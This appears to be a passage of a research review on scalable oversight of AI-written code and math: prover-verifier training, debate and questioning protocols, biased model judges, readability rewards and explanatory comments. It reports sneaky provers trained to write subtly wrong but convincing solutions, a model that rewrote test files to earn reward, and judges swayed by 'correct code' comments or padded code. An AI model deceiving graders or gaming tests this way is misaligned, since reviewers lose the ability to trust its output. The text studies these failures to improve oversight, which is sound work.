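For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover without a verifier, rewarding it only when its final answer was right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy fell sharply as solutions reached the maximum length.

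The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without calculators or scratch paper. People reliably told the untrained prover's correct solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the prover trained for correctness, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors with the trained prover's solutions.

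Length explains some of this. Nobody can check three derivations in the time allowed for one, and the gap might shrink if reviewers had an hour per solution. But reviewers' time is limited, and a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage a model from writing solutions that take too long to check. The result complements the code study by Wen and colleagues, in which the reward came from two easy tests and the model learned to write incorrect programs that people accepted. Here the reward was accurate, and the model's answers improved while people's ability to judge them declined.

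Developers now routinely train "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, by rewarding correct answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared the working of 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave a small model progressively longer portions of a larger model's working and recorded how often it reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write working that was slightly less useful to the small ones, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came eleventh on usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, came first. The comparison is consistent with the OpenAI result but doesn't confirm its cause, because these models differ in much besides their rewards and continuing a model's working is a different task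 from judging it.

### What changed over the rounds

When training included the verifier, the helpful role's accuracy rose from round to round and its solutions remained coherent. Its final accuracy was well above the starting model's but below that of the model trained on correctness alone. This shortfall is known as the legibility tax. Verifiers from later rounds also more often picked a correct solution from a batch that was half correct and half wrong, and the sneaky role generally needed more training to fool them.

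In the main human study, which covered the helpful role, 75 people judged solutions from different training rounds, from the untrained prover and from the correctness-only model, all under the 45-second limit. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected about 16,000 judgements. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, worked for at most four hours, and received no feedback on whether their verdicts were right. Over the rounds, people became more accurate and needed less time to reach a correct verdict. Kirchner and colleagues write that they found this transfer to people surprising, since the prover's training used no human judgements and the pressure to write checkable solutions came entirely from a small model.

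By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the model's solutions before prover-verifier training. The training therefore made the prover more accurate with little change in legibility. The solutions were already legible at the start because the model had just been trained on mathematics that people had written for other people to read.

The wrong solutions in this study were also the helpful prover's own mistakes. That prover was not rewarded for being wrong, so the study measures how well people spot honest errors. The evidence on soundness, meaning whether people can resist errors written to persuade them, is much weaker.

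The human result for sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people judged them with a limit of one minute each. They labelled a fairly high proportion correctly, but that proportion fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have improved their later judgements, so the true decline could be larger than the recorded one, but fatigue or boredom could also have caused the entire decline. The same doubt applies to the human results for provers trained on convincingness alone and for a verifier as large as the prover, which also come from the pilot.

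Other evidence does suggest that the sneaky solutions became subtler. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, as would be expected if each had a single flaw among increasingly sound steps. In an example from OpenAI's summary, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The sneaky solution from the first round is correct until the last step, where it gives 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, gets 15 for Shawna's age, and correctly calculates that 5 times 15 is 75.

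A grader who checks only the arithmetic catches the first error and misses the second, where every calculation is right but one number doesn't match the problem. The interval function has the second kind of error, because its strict comparison is wrong only in that it doesn't match what the user asked for.

This development could both help and hinder efforts to make people better judges. Subtle wrong solutions are good training material for a verifier, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest using them to train models that write critiques. But the process that produces a legible helpful prover also produces a model skilled at deceiving people. The two share the same weights, and the instructions determine which one a user gets.

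### How weak the verifier can be

The researchers varied the verifier's size and kept the prover's fixed. Training went much the same way for verifiers with between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's compute. Across this range, the helpful role improved, and each new verifier was harder for the sneaky role to fool.

With the verifier at one ten-thousandth scale, training became unstable, and the prover was weak and wrote degenerate text. In one solution, it spent most of the first paragraph announcing that it would define useful concepts, then answered a question about someone's age in dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a small verifier may be unable to check the work, in which case the prover is rewarded for whatever features the verifier happens to respond to.

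Training with a verifier as large as the prover also failed, but in a different way. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers think a likely reason is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. It may also matter that a strong verifier can follow reasoning that a person can't, so passing its checks puts little pressure on the prover to write plainly.

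The boundaries of this range are uncertain. The researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions for a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute and used the same mix for the other verifiers, and they say poor settings may explain the failures at the extremes. The pattern still matters for supervising much more capable models this way, because if a verifier can be too small, a fixed verifier will eventually become too small as provers grow. Human reviewers are fixed verifiers too, and nobody knows where a reviewer with 45 seconds falls on this scale.

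### What the method would need for code

Kirchner and colleagues use an obscure sorting program as an example of illegible output, and they would like to extend their work to coding, among other areas. They describe the method as general "as long as there is a finite set of final answer labels". Their mathematics problems meet this condition because each has one right answer, which a computer algebra tool compares with the prover's last line.

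A coding task has no single answer to compare against. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a problem $x$ has a set $Y_x$ of acceptable programs, which may differ in their algorithms, structure and names. If $c(x,z)$ is 1 whenever program $z$ belongs to $Y_x$, the only labels are "correct" and "wrong", and the theorem's proof still works. Hammond and Adam-Day frame code checking this way, with a specification and a program as the input and a yes-or-no verdict as the output. But the labels are hard to work out, because for most tasks nobody can list $Y_x$, and no general procedure decides whether a program belongs to it.

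Hidden tests are the practical substitute, but some programs that pass them all may lie outside $Y_x$. *Propose, Solve, Verify* calls such a check unsound and notes that many researchers have observed this problem in tests of model-written code.

Gaps in the hidden tests would affect every part of the game. If the tests for the interval task contained no touching intervals, both faulty functions from the first section would count as correct. The helpful role would be rewarded for writing them, provided that the verifier scored them highly, and the verifier would learn to score them above programs that fail a test. The sneaky role would have no reason to use the fault, because its programs have to fail a hidden test. It would earn most from programs that fail a single test on some rare input and otherwise look correct. The verifier would therefore never see a labelled example of a bug that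 the hidden tests miss. To teach the grader about bugs it would otherwise overlook, the tests have to be much more thorough than the grader's own checks.

The pairwise loss also needs both a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, so a task contributes nothing if the generator always succeeds or always fails. Generators produce plenty of correct and wrong solutions to grade-school problems. On a difficult programming task, however, hundreds of attempts may contain no correct program, and the verifier then learns nothing from the tasks where a reviewer most needs help.

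Code is also harder to verify because correct programs for the same task can look very different from each other, and a familiar-looking program can contain a bug. Kirchner and colleagues describe the solutions to their own problems as quite standardised, and a small model can learn what a good one looks like. A verifier that learned to favour familiar code would reject unusual but correct programs, and the signed relative reward would then push the generator towards conventional code. That might help human reviewers, who also read conventional code more easily, but it would penalise a faster algorithm that the verifier didn't recognise.

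Finally, a mathematical solution can be rewritten for clarity without changing the answer the user receives, but with code, the grader reads the same program that the user runs. Unless the generator delivers a separate explanation or proof, making a program easier to check means changing the program itself, which can alter its speed, memory use or behaviour.

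## Has prover-verifier training been tried on code?

Prover-verifier training has only partly been tried on code. Hammond and Adam-Day trained a small model to judge Python programs by questioning a larger one. The larger model hadn't written the programs, so the training could improve the arguments about code and the grading of it, but not the code. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a code-writing model against a smaller verifier that learns from the writer's attempts.

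### Programs with a planted bug

The programs came from APPS, the collection that Wen and colleagues used. For each problem, Hammond and Adam-Day took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plant a bug in one. They asked for a bug that was hard to spot and made the program fail on a small fraction of inputs. They kept the altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one of the problem's tests. This left 4,877 problems, each with a correct and a faulty program, and they set aside a tenth of the data for testing.

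The median edit distance between a program and its faulty version was seven characters inserted, deleted or replaced. In one example, a comparison with 4 becomes a comparison with 5, so a counter that should cycle through three values cycles through four. The bug in the interval function is about the same size.

Planted bugs are convenient because the label is known, but they differ from a generator's own mistakes. A model that misunderstands a problem may write a program that no small change would fix. The programs also stayed the same throughout training, so the bugs never adapted to the grader, whereas the bugs from Wen and colleagues' generator did. GPT-4o-mini both planted the bugs and served as the verifier that had to find them.

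### Ways of consulting a stronger model

The provers were GPT-4o, the larger model. The researchers compared a verifier working alone with several *protocols*, which are rules for who may send messages to whom.

| Protocol | How the verifier reaches a verdict |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | It reads the problem and the program. |
| One-way advice | It also reads one message from a prover arguing for acceptance. |
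| Merlin-Arthur | It reads one message, without knowing whether a helpful or an unhelpful prover sent it. |
| Debate | It questions two provers, one arguing for acceptance and one for rejection. |
| One questioned prover | It puts several questions to a prover arguing for acceptance. |
| Two questioned provers | It questions two provers with the same aim, who cannot communicate with each other. |

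A prover that the verifier questions has to argue for acceptance whether or not the program is correct. The same prover therefore plays both of Kirchner and colleagues' roles, helpful when the program is correct and sneaky when it contains a bug. Half the programs contain a bug, and the verifier has this information. With two provers, the verifier can question both and look for contradictions.

Hammond and Adam-Day designed the questioning protocols to avoid the theoretical weakness they had found in the earlier game. Let $W_1$ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any correct program, and $W_0$ its highest probability of error on any faulty one. The verifier minimises $W_1 + W_0$, while a single questioned prover minimises $W_1 - W_0$. Both benefit when the verifier accepts correct programs, and they conflict only over faulty ones. A proof system is valid here if its error rates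 on correct and faulty programs add up to less than 1. If a valid proof system exists for the problem, then the valid ones are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first.

### Learning from successful conversations

The researchers trained the models with eight rounds of *expert iteration*, in which a model learns to imitate its own successes. In each round, the prover and verifier discussed a tenth of the programs. The researchers kept conversations that ended in a correct verdict as training examples for the verifier, and conversations that ended in the verdict a prover was arguing for as examples for that prover. They then fine-tuned the original models on the examples from that round and all earlier ones.

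Expert iteration is simpler than the reinforcement learning in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, but its verifier never trains on the arguments that fooled it. If the prover persuades the verifier to accept a faulty program, that conversation becomes a training example for the prover, but the verifier's data exclude it because the verdict was wrong. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier did train on such arguments. Expert iteration also doesn't directly minimise the worst-case errors in the theory, and Hammond and Adam-Day list the gap between their training and their theory as a limitation.

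### What questioning achieved

Every protocol was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The two questioning protocols improved most, by "around 11%", but Hammond and Adam-Day don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. From a hypothetical baseline of 60% accuracy, a gain of 11 percentage points would give 71%, while a relative gain of 11% would give about 67%.

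Even before fine-tuning, the verifier was more accurate at all three APPS difficulty levels when it could question GPT-4o than when it worked alone. GPT-4o's answers evidently contained useful information even though it always argued for acceptance.

The improvement described is mainly in completeness. The verifier rejected fewer correct programs with the questioning protocols than with the others. There was plenty of room for this improvement because the verifier on its own had accepted too few programs. But soundness depends on the false positive rate, and the paper's discussion doesn't highlight a fall in that rate.

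The researchers approximated worst-case performance by running each test program through each protocol ten times and counting the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the verifier alone, and the one in which the verifier questions two provers did best.

This measure is a weak test of soundness. A verifier that is wrong about a program 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so the count misses many programs that usually fool it. The measure also favours inconsistent verdicts. A verifier that decided by coin toss would be wrong all ten times on only about one program in a thousand, yet it is not valid by Hammond and Adam-Day's definition because its two error rates add up to 1. After training, the lone verifier tended to be either always right or always wrong about a given program, while verdicts under most protocols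 still varied, so some of the apparent robustness may come from inconsistency.

### A stronger baseline

The lone verifier became even less likely to accept code during training. Expert iteration explains why, because it trains the verifier only on its own correct verdicts. For example, a verifier that accepts 10 of 50 correct programs and rejects 45 of 50 faulty ones reaches 55 correct verdicts, of which 45 (82%) are rejections. Training on those verdicts teaches it to reject even more often.

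Debate had the same problem. Hammond and Adam-Day's leading explanation is that arguing for rejection is easier, because that prover only has to claim that one line is wrong, while its opponent has to defend every line.

They therefore tried a "stabilised" version of expert iteration. For a share of the conversations, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label and kept the conversation even if the original verdict was wrong. That share started at 80% and fell steadily to zero. The verifier could now learn from conversations that had fooled it, and its training data contained more acceptances.

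The lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy changed only slightly, rising for some and falling for others. Much of the original advantage of around 11% therefore came from comparing the protocols with a poorly trained baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day plot the new accuracies but don't give a new figure for the advantage. The case for interaction is stronger on the worst-case measure, although the problem of inconsistent verdicts remains. Stabilised training helped every protocol on that measure, and debate did particularly well.

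It's also unclear whether the verifier learned to check code or only to judge a prover's answers. In a simpler experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs, each a set of points joined by links, were the same except for how the points were labelled. An effective check is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. When the verifier could question a prover, it learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly.

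The coding transcripts contain nothing so decisive. In one conversation after training, the verifier asks how a program handles ties, negative numbers and a list with one element. Each time, the prover answers that the code handles the case, and the verifier accepts. The verifier never picks a specific list, works out the right answer and compares it with the program's output. In the interval task, it would expose the bug if it asked what the function returns for [1,2] and [2,3] and checked the reply against the code. One transcript isn't enough to establish what the verifier usually does. In a conference talk on the work, Hammond and Adam-Day concluded that there was "still much progress to be made on training algorithms".

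A prover that received the tangled interval function could learn to describe it more persuasively, but it couldn't rename the variables or put the comparison in a separate function. Even a much better result in this experiment therefore wouldn't show whether training a generator against a verifier makes its programs easier to check, or how much such training would reduce its coding ability.

### Choosing programs to please a weaker judge

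The closest experiment on written code is in Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, which selects among finished programs instead of changing the generator's weights. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 programs for each of ten questions from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, estimated the probability that each program was correct. The researchers then simulated drawing $n$ programs at random and keeping the one with the highest score. If a program ranks $k$th from the bottom among $N$, the probability of selecting it is

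$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $N = 50$, the judge's top-rated program has a 2% chance of selection when $n = 1$ and a 33% chance when $n = 20$. As $n$ grew, the judge's confidence in the selected programs rose but fewer of them were correct, so selection alone was enough to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Arcadia Alignment then added a critic, also played by Sonnet 4.6, which had to argue that each program was wrong. When the judge saw the critic's argument, it approved fewer programs, and more of the selected ones were correct. Letting the program's author reply raised accuracy further. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference. The same pattern appeared on a different set of randomly chosen questions, though both sets were small.

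One of the published critiques shows how fragile the judge's verdicts can be. The problem asks for the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$, starting at the centre. The program uses the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$. With two arms of length 1, the walk reaches one end in one step, returns to the centre in another, and then needs three more on average to reach the other end. The correct answer is therefore 5, but the formula gives 6.

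The weaker critique tried this case but also calculated 6, so it found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critique claimed that the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment present this as a successful counterexample. The verdict was right and the input exposes the bug, but the stronger critique's calculation was wrong, and the judge accepted it.

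*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also found that a critic's value varies. On programming and logic puzzles, adding a critic, compared with using a single adviser, raised weak judges' macro-F1 scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. A critic helped only when it could offer something the judge could use. This experiment didn't train the generator either.

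### Partial matches in training

Other researchers have combined some of the necessary parts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained Google's 2.5 Flash with rewards from the weaker 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and quickly overtook it. But the judge was never retrained, and the researchers measured accuracy by comparing final answers with reference answers, which suits problems with one right answer better than it suits programs. Kim and Lee retrained the verifier and used a sneaky role, but they worked on mathematics.

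Two related methods train a generator alongside another learned model for different purposes. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes RL-Tango as using a verifier's judgements of individual steps to improve the generator's solutions. The method's reported benefits don't include making those solutions easier for a weaker grader to check. *RLAC* (2025) uses an adversarial critic for open-ended tasks. The critic has to find faults but, unlike a grader, doesn't have to recognise when there are none.

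Prover-verifier training may have been tried less on code because developers can run code to check it. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports that tests and other fixed rules have replaced learned reward models in much of reinforcement learning for code. Developers who do use a model's judgment may limit its influence. For example, *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends ignoring a model judge's score whenever a program fails the automatic checks.

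Researchers who train code generation and verification together often use one model for both. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) and *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) train models to write programs and tests. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to write programs and to score pairs of them. The training rewards programs for passing every test, regardless of the verifier's scores, so it doesn't directly reward checkable code. The joint training still produced more accurate programs than reinforcement learning on code generation alone.

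*$V_1$* also describes a way joint training can fail. If the verification task includes pairs of incorrect programs, the model can start writing empty or obviously wrong programs, because they are trivial to judge and so make verification rewards easy to earn.

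## Do readable style and written explanations help a grader judge correctly?

Prover-verifier training rewards the generator based on a grader's verdict. Developers can instead reward qualities they expect to help any grader, such as a readable style or a written explanation. This is simpler because it doesn't require training a verifier. But it only works if these qualities help graders judge more accurately, and most research on readability measures the style of the code rather than how accurately readers judge it.

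### Scoring readability

The oldest way to score readability is to have developers rate short pieces of code, then train a classifier on those ratings to label new code as readable or unreadable. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) lists only three datasets that record individual developers' ratings, and argues that readability depends on the reader as well as the program.

Structural measures don't require ratings. A script can count comments, check names against conventions or calculate cyclomatic complexity. These measures are easy to compute but narrow. A reward based on complexity would be the same for both faulty interval functions. A reward based on naming would be higher for the clear version, but it wouldn't depend on whether the comparison was `<` or `<=`.

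A language model can also read the code and score it, but the score then depends partly on that model's preferences. A *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish human-written code from the generator's, can be used instead. This makes human code the standard, so nobody has to list the features that make code readable.

None of these scores depends on whether the program works, so developers usually combine them with tests. One safeguard is a gate, which rewards the extra quality only if the program passes the tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes one such method, which rewards a model's reasoning only when it leads to correct code.

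### Rewarding fixes that look human

Damani and colleagues put a gate in front of a discriminator. When they rewarded a bug-fixing model only for passing tests, it rewrote whole programs. Their alternative gives a fix $y$ to problem $x$ the reward

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes every test}] \times D(x,y),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote the fix. A fix that fails any test earns nothing, however human it looks.

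The generator and the discriminator start as copies of the same seven-billion-parameter model and train together. The discriminator receives the problem, the buggy program and a proposed fix, but not the generator's reasoning. It learns to distinguish the generator's passing fixes from human ones. The generator then learns from the reward, while the discriminator keeps adjusting to the generator's latest fixes.

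Suppose, with invented numbers, that complete rewrites make up 2% of human fixes but 60% of the generator's, and small edits make up the rest. If a type of fix has share $h$ among human fixes and share $g$ among the generator's, the best possible discriminator gives it a score of $h/(h+g)$. A passing rewrite therefore scores 0.02/0.62, or about 0.03, while a passing small edit scores 0.98/1.38, or about 0.71. This difference pushes the generator towards small edits. As it shifts, both scores approach 0.5, and once its mix of fixes matches the human one, the discriminator no longer favours either type.

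The researchers used 22,000 faulty programs for training and 500 for testing. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the test reward alone, and edit sizes closely matched those of human fixes. A generator rewarded only by the discriminator also learned to make small, human-looking edits, but it didn't become more accurate.

Damani and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the fixes, and their discriminator estimates who wrote the code, not whether it is correct. If the tests contained no touching intervals, the clear interval function would pass the gate, and the discriminator would have little reason to give it a low score, because people often confuse `<` with `<=`.

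A second experiment tested reward hacking on a task that required combining three or four integers to reach a target number. The three-billion-parameter model had to return a solution file and an unchanged copy of a test file. The training reward was based on running the returned solution against the returned tests, so the model could earn reward by rewriting the tests. The researchers measured true accuracy with the original test file. The discriminator's examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini model rather than from people, and a tenth of them contained the cheat.

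With the test reward alone, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the tests instead. Damani and colleagues tried a common remedy, penalising the model for drifting from one trained on the examples, but the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength. Adding the discriminator reduced it to 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating still increased briefly early in training. They suggest that once it became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work, and the reward for it fell sharply.

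This is good evidence that learning what normal work looks like can block a conspicuous cheat. An altered test file is conspicuous because it is visible in the output and rare in the examples. The result doesn't carry over to the mistakes that mislead reviewers, because plausible bugs are neither visible nor rare.

The discriminator may also learn the wrong features. In a parallel experiment on stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and training became unstable until the researchers replaced the full text with short descriptions of each story. In bug fixing, where each fix starts from an existing program, the discriminator read whole programs without this problem. Code written from scratch varies more in length, comments and layout, which would give a discriminator more superficial differences to use.

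### Steering style inside the model

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, changed a model's style without training its weights. They wrote pairs of programs that differed in one feature, namely the density of comments, the quality of names or cyclomatic complexity. They ran each pair through the model and recorded the difference between its internal activations. From many such differences they extracted one main direction $d_k$ for each feature, and required the three directions to be perpendicular so that they would interfere less. When the model runs, they add these directions to its activations $h$:

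$$h \leftarrow h + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + c_3 d_3.$$

Each coefficient $c_k$ sets the strength of one feature. A team could, without retraining, raise the first coefficient for a beginner who wants more comments and lower it for an expert. Readability depends on the reader, so adjustable coefficients suit it better than a single fixed reward.

In tests on three open models of 13 to 15 billion parameters, steering made them better at recognising readable code and relatively more likely to produce the readable version of a program. Correctness fell as the steering coefficients grew, but at selected settings the loss was between 0.28% and 0.95%. Gao and colleagues measured correctness by asking the steered model to pick the right program from four options, which is easier than writing one. They also didn't test whether readers judged the steered code more accurately.

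The method by Damani and colleagues uses the gate to tie style to correctness. Steering has no such tie, so it can raise comment density by adding false comments. For example, a comment above the interval function that reads "touching intervals are merged" raises the density even if the function doesn't merge them.

### Explanations that a grader can test

The comment about touching intervals matches the user's request but not the code, so a grader who checks the comment only against the request will miss the bug and approve the code.

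The generator could write the same sentence above a correct program, so the sentence alone is no evidence. In terms of probability, an explanation $e$ changes the odds that a program is correct by the ratio

$$\frac{P(e \mid \text{correct})}{P(e \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

If the generator writes the comment equally often for correct and wrong programs, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a grader who thought the program 80% likely to be correct should still think so after reading the comment. Suppose instead that the comment leads the grader to check the comparison, and that this check exposes 70% of wrong programs and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones. When the check finds nothing, the ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and this evidence, which comes entirely from the check, raises the probability from 80% to about 93%.

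Explanations differ in how much checking they make possible. A design note such as "intervals are closed, so a shared endpoint counts as overlap" lets the grader confirm that the generator understood the request, but doesn't show whether the code implements that rule. A line-by-line justification might claim that the fourth line extends the last interval when the next one starts at or before its end. The line uses `<` instead of `<=`, so a grader can refute the claim by reading one symbol. A worked example allows more checking because it traces a specific input. For [1,2] and [2,3], the function finds that 2 is not less than 2 and starts a new interval. Writing out these steps honestly exposes the bug, and hiding it would require the generator to lie about a single comparison. A claim such as "handles all edge cases correctly" gives the grader no particular line or input to examine.

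### Programmers and comments

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether comments help people judge *assertions*, which are lines of code that state what must be true and raise an error if it isn't. Their 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, each reviewed up to ten assertions. Each assertion described the result of a short function, and participants decided whether the description was right, assuming that the function was correct. Half the assertions were wrong. Each assertion came with an accurate comment, an inaccurate one (too strict, too loose or simply wrong), or no comment.

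Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If half of all assertions are wrong, about 41% of the ones these reviewers accept are wrong. Experience made no detectable difference.

The comments gave no overall benefit, even when they were exact. People took about 115 seconds per assertion with an exact comment and 94 with no comment, and were not significantly more accurate. Loose comments, which left out a condition that the assertion contained, did the clearest harm. People were less accurate with them than with exact comments, though the evidence for this is only moderately strong (p = 0.037, with no correction for multiple comparisons). They were also more confident with loose comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Accuracy was 54.3% with loose comments and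 62.7% with no comment, but Kaufman and colleagues call that difference anecdotal.

An exact comment may have failed to help because it faithfully describes even a wrong assertion, so the reader still has to notice that the assertion means the wrong thing. A follow-up study in which ten programmers thought aloud supports this explanation. They mostly matched the parts of the assertion against the parts of the function's description, which catches a requirement that is missing altogether but not an error in an assertion that seems to include every part.

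The worst case was a function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. The wrong assertion mentions sorting, membership of both lists and a count of one, so it appears to cover every requirement. But it keeps duplicates from the first list. For [1,1,2] and [1,4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1,1]. Only 10% of participants identified this assertion as wrong, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. Working through a concrete input would have exposed the fault, but participants in the follow-up mostly used failing examples to confirm a suspicion they already had.

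Comments can also affect whether people use code, which is a separate question from whether they judge it correctly. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions with or without comments, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled the AI's solutions. Comments significantly affected adoption regardless of the programmer's expertise. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI recommendations even when the explanations were incorrect.

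That study also cites contrary evidence that people with little programming experience could use plain-language descriptions to understand and repair AI-written code, especially when the descriptions explained jargon and showed what happened as the code ran. This fits the interval example, where an execution trace is more useful than a summary.

Readers don't necessarily prefer the explanations that help them check code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) covers research in which students offered line-by-line explanations, summaries and lists of concepts liked summaries best. In another study it covers, 93% of generated explanations contained at least one correct statement, but half contained an incorrect one and a third failed to mention a logical error in the code. The models in that study are several years old, and current ones probably do better. But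 a reward based on readers' preferences would still favour summaries, which leave the most out.

### What sways a model judge

Model judges also have weaknesses. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on human-written solutions to 200 beginners' contest problems, with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem in each of five languages. The researchers changed the programs without altering their behaviour, then asked the models whether each program was correct.

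The simplest change was adding the comment "correct code" at the top of every program. The table gives the results for Python, with overall accuracy averaged over correct and wrong programs.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% | 73.9% → 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% | 71.6% → 70.0% |
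| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% | 72.5% → 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% | 66.3% → 70.7% |

Every judge accepted more programs of both kinds. For the last two, overall accuracy went up, although the comment was identical on every program and so could not distinguish right from wrong. These judges had been too strict, and the comment made them more lenient. If acceptance rises by $\Delta a$ for correct programs and by $\Delta f$ for wrong ones, and a share $c$ of programs is correct, accuracy changes by

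$$c\,\Delta a - (1-c)\,\Delta f.$$

Explanations raise Llama's accuracy by about 4 points when half the programs are correct, but would lower it by about 13 if only a fifth were. So if a study reports higher accuracy with explanations but doesn't separate wrongly accepted programs from wrongly rejected ones, the grader may only have become more lenient.

Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 84.7% to 60.5%, and its rejection of wrong ones rose from 63.1% to 82.5%. Those comments conflicted with the request, whereas the false comment in the interval example agrees with the request and conflicts only with the code. It therefore works more like an assurance that the code is correct than a reason for suspicion.

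Some of the judges' preferences conflict with human ones. Replacing variable names with random strings of 24 letters usually made the models judge code more favourably, although people would find it harder to follow. Adding eight unused functions raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 36.5% to about 53%. A generator trained with this judge could get more reward by padding its code, which would make the code worse for human reviewers. Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging made it somewhat less susceptible, but the "correct code" comment still increased its acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points.

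These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found related weaknesses in two open judges based on Qwen models and in a GPT-based one. Each judge chose between two candidates for the same coding task. The researchers changed only the text around the candidates, for example by adding an appeal to authority or by describing one candidate as a refined version. Several of these cues moved verdicts towards the candidate they favoured, which improved accuracy when that candidate was the better one and reduced it substantially when it was not. A generator that writes the message accompanying its code could add such cues to every program.

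### A description translated from the code

An explanation is more trustworthy if the generator can't choose what goes in it. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system that derives the explanation from the program. Literate programming is an older practice of writing programs as documents for people to read.

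The system parses the generated Python and uses fixed rules to translate each construct into restricted English, preserving conditions, loops and the flow of data. A language model writes only the parts that the rules handle badly, mainly calls to software libraries. The system then links each requirement in the user's request to the matching lines of the description. A language model looks for mismatches and asks the user about them, showing the relevant lines. The user can accept the suggested change, keep the description or clarify the request, and the system repairs the code. Automatic checks then cover details of the programming language and any stated properties.

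For the interval task, the description would include the condition that the next start is less than the last end. Ideally, the system would show this condition next to the request and ask whether equal endpoints should merge, which the user can answer without reading Python. But the rules largely keep arithmetic and comparisons as symbols, so the tangled version of the code would probably produce a tangled sentence. In that case, much depends on whether the system asks about equal endpoints.

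Yuan and colleagues first studied about 200 bugs from each of two recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Two programmers judged that 82% to 83% of the bugs could be recognised from the description. Of those, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something unspecified and the model guessed. Clearer code alone can't resolve these cases, because only the user knows what they wanted.

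The system raised the share of programs that passed all their checks from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. It also did better than a method in which users edit ordinary comments. But most of the "users" were language models that had seen the reference solution. Although they could respond only to what the system presented to them, they knew the intended behaviour in more detail than most people would.

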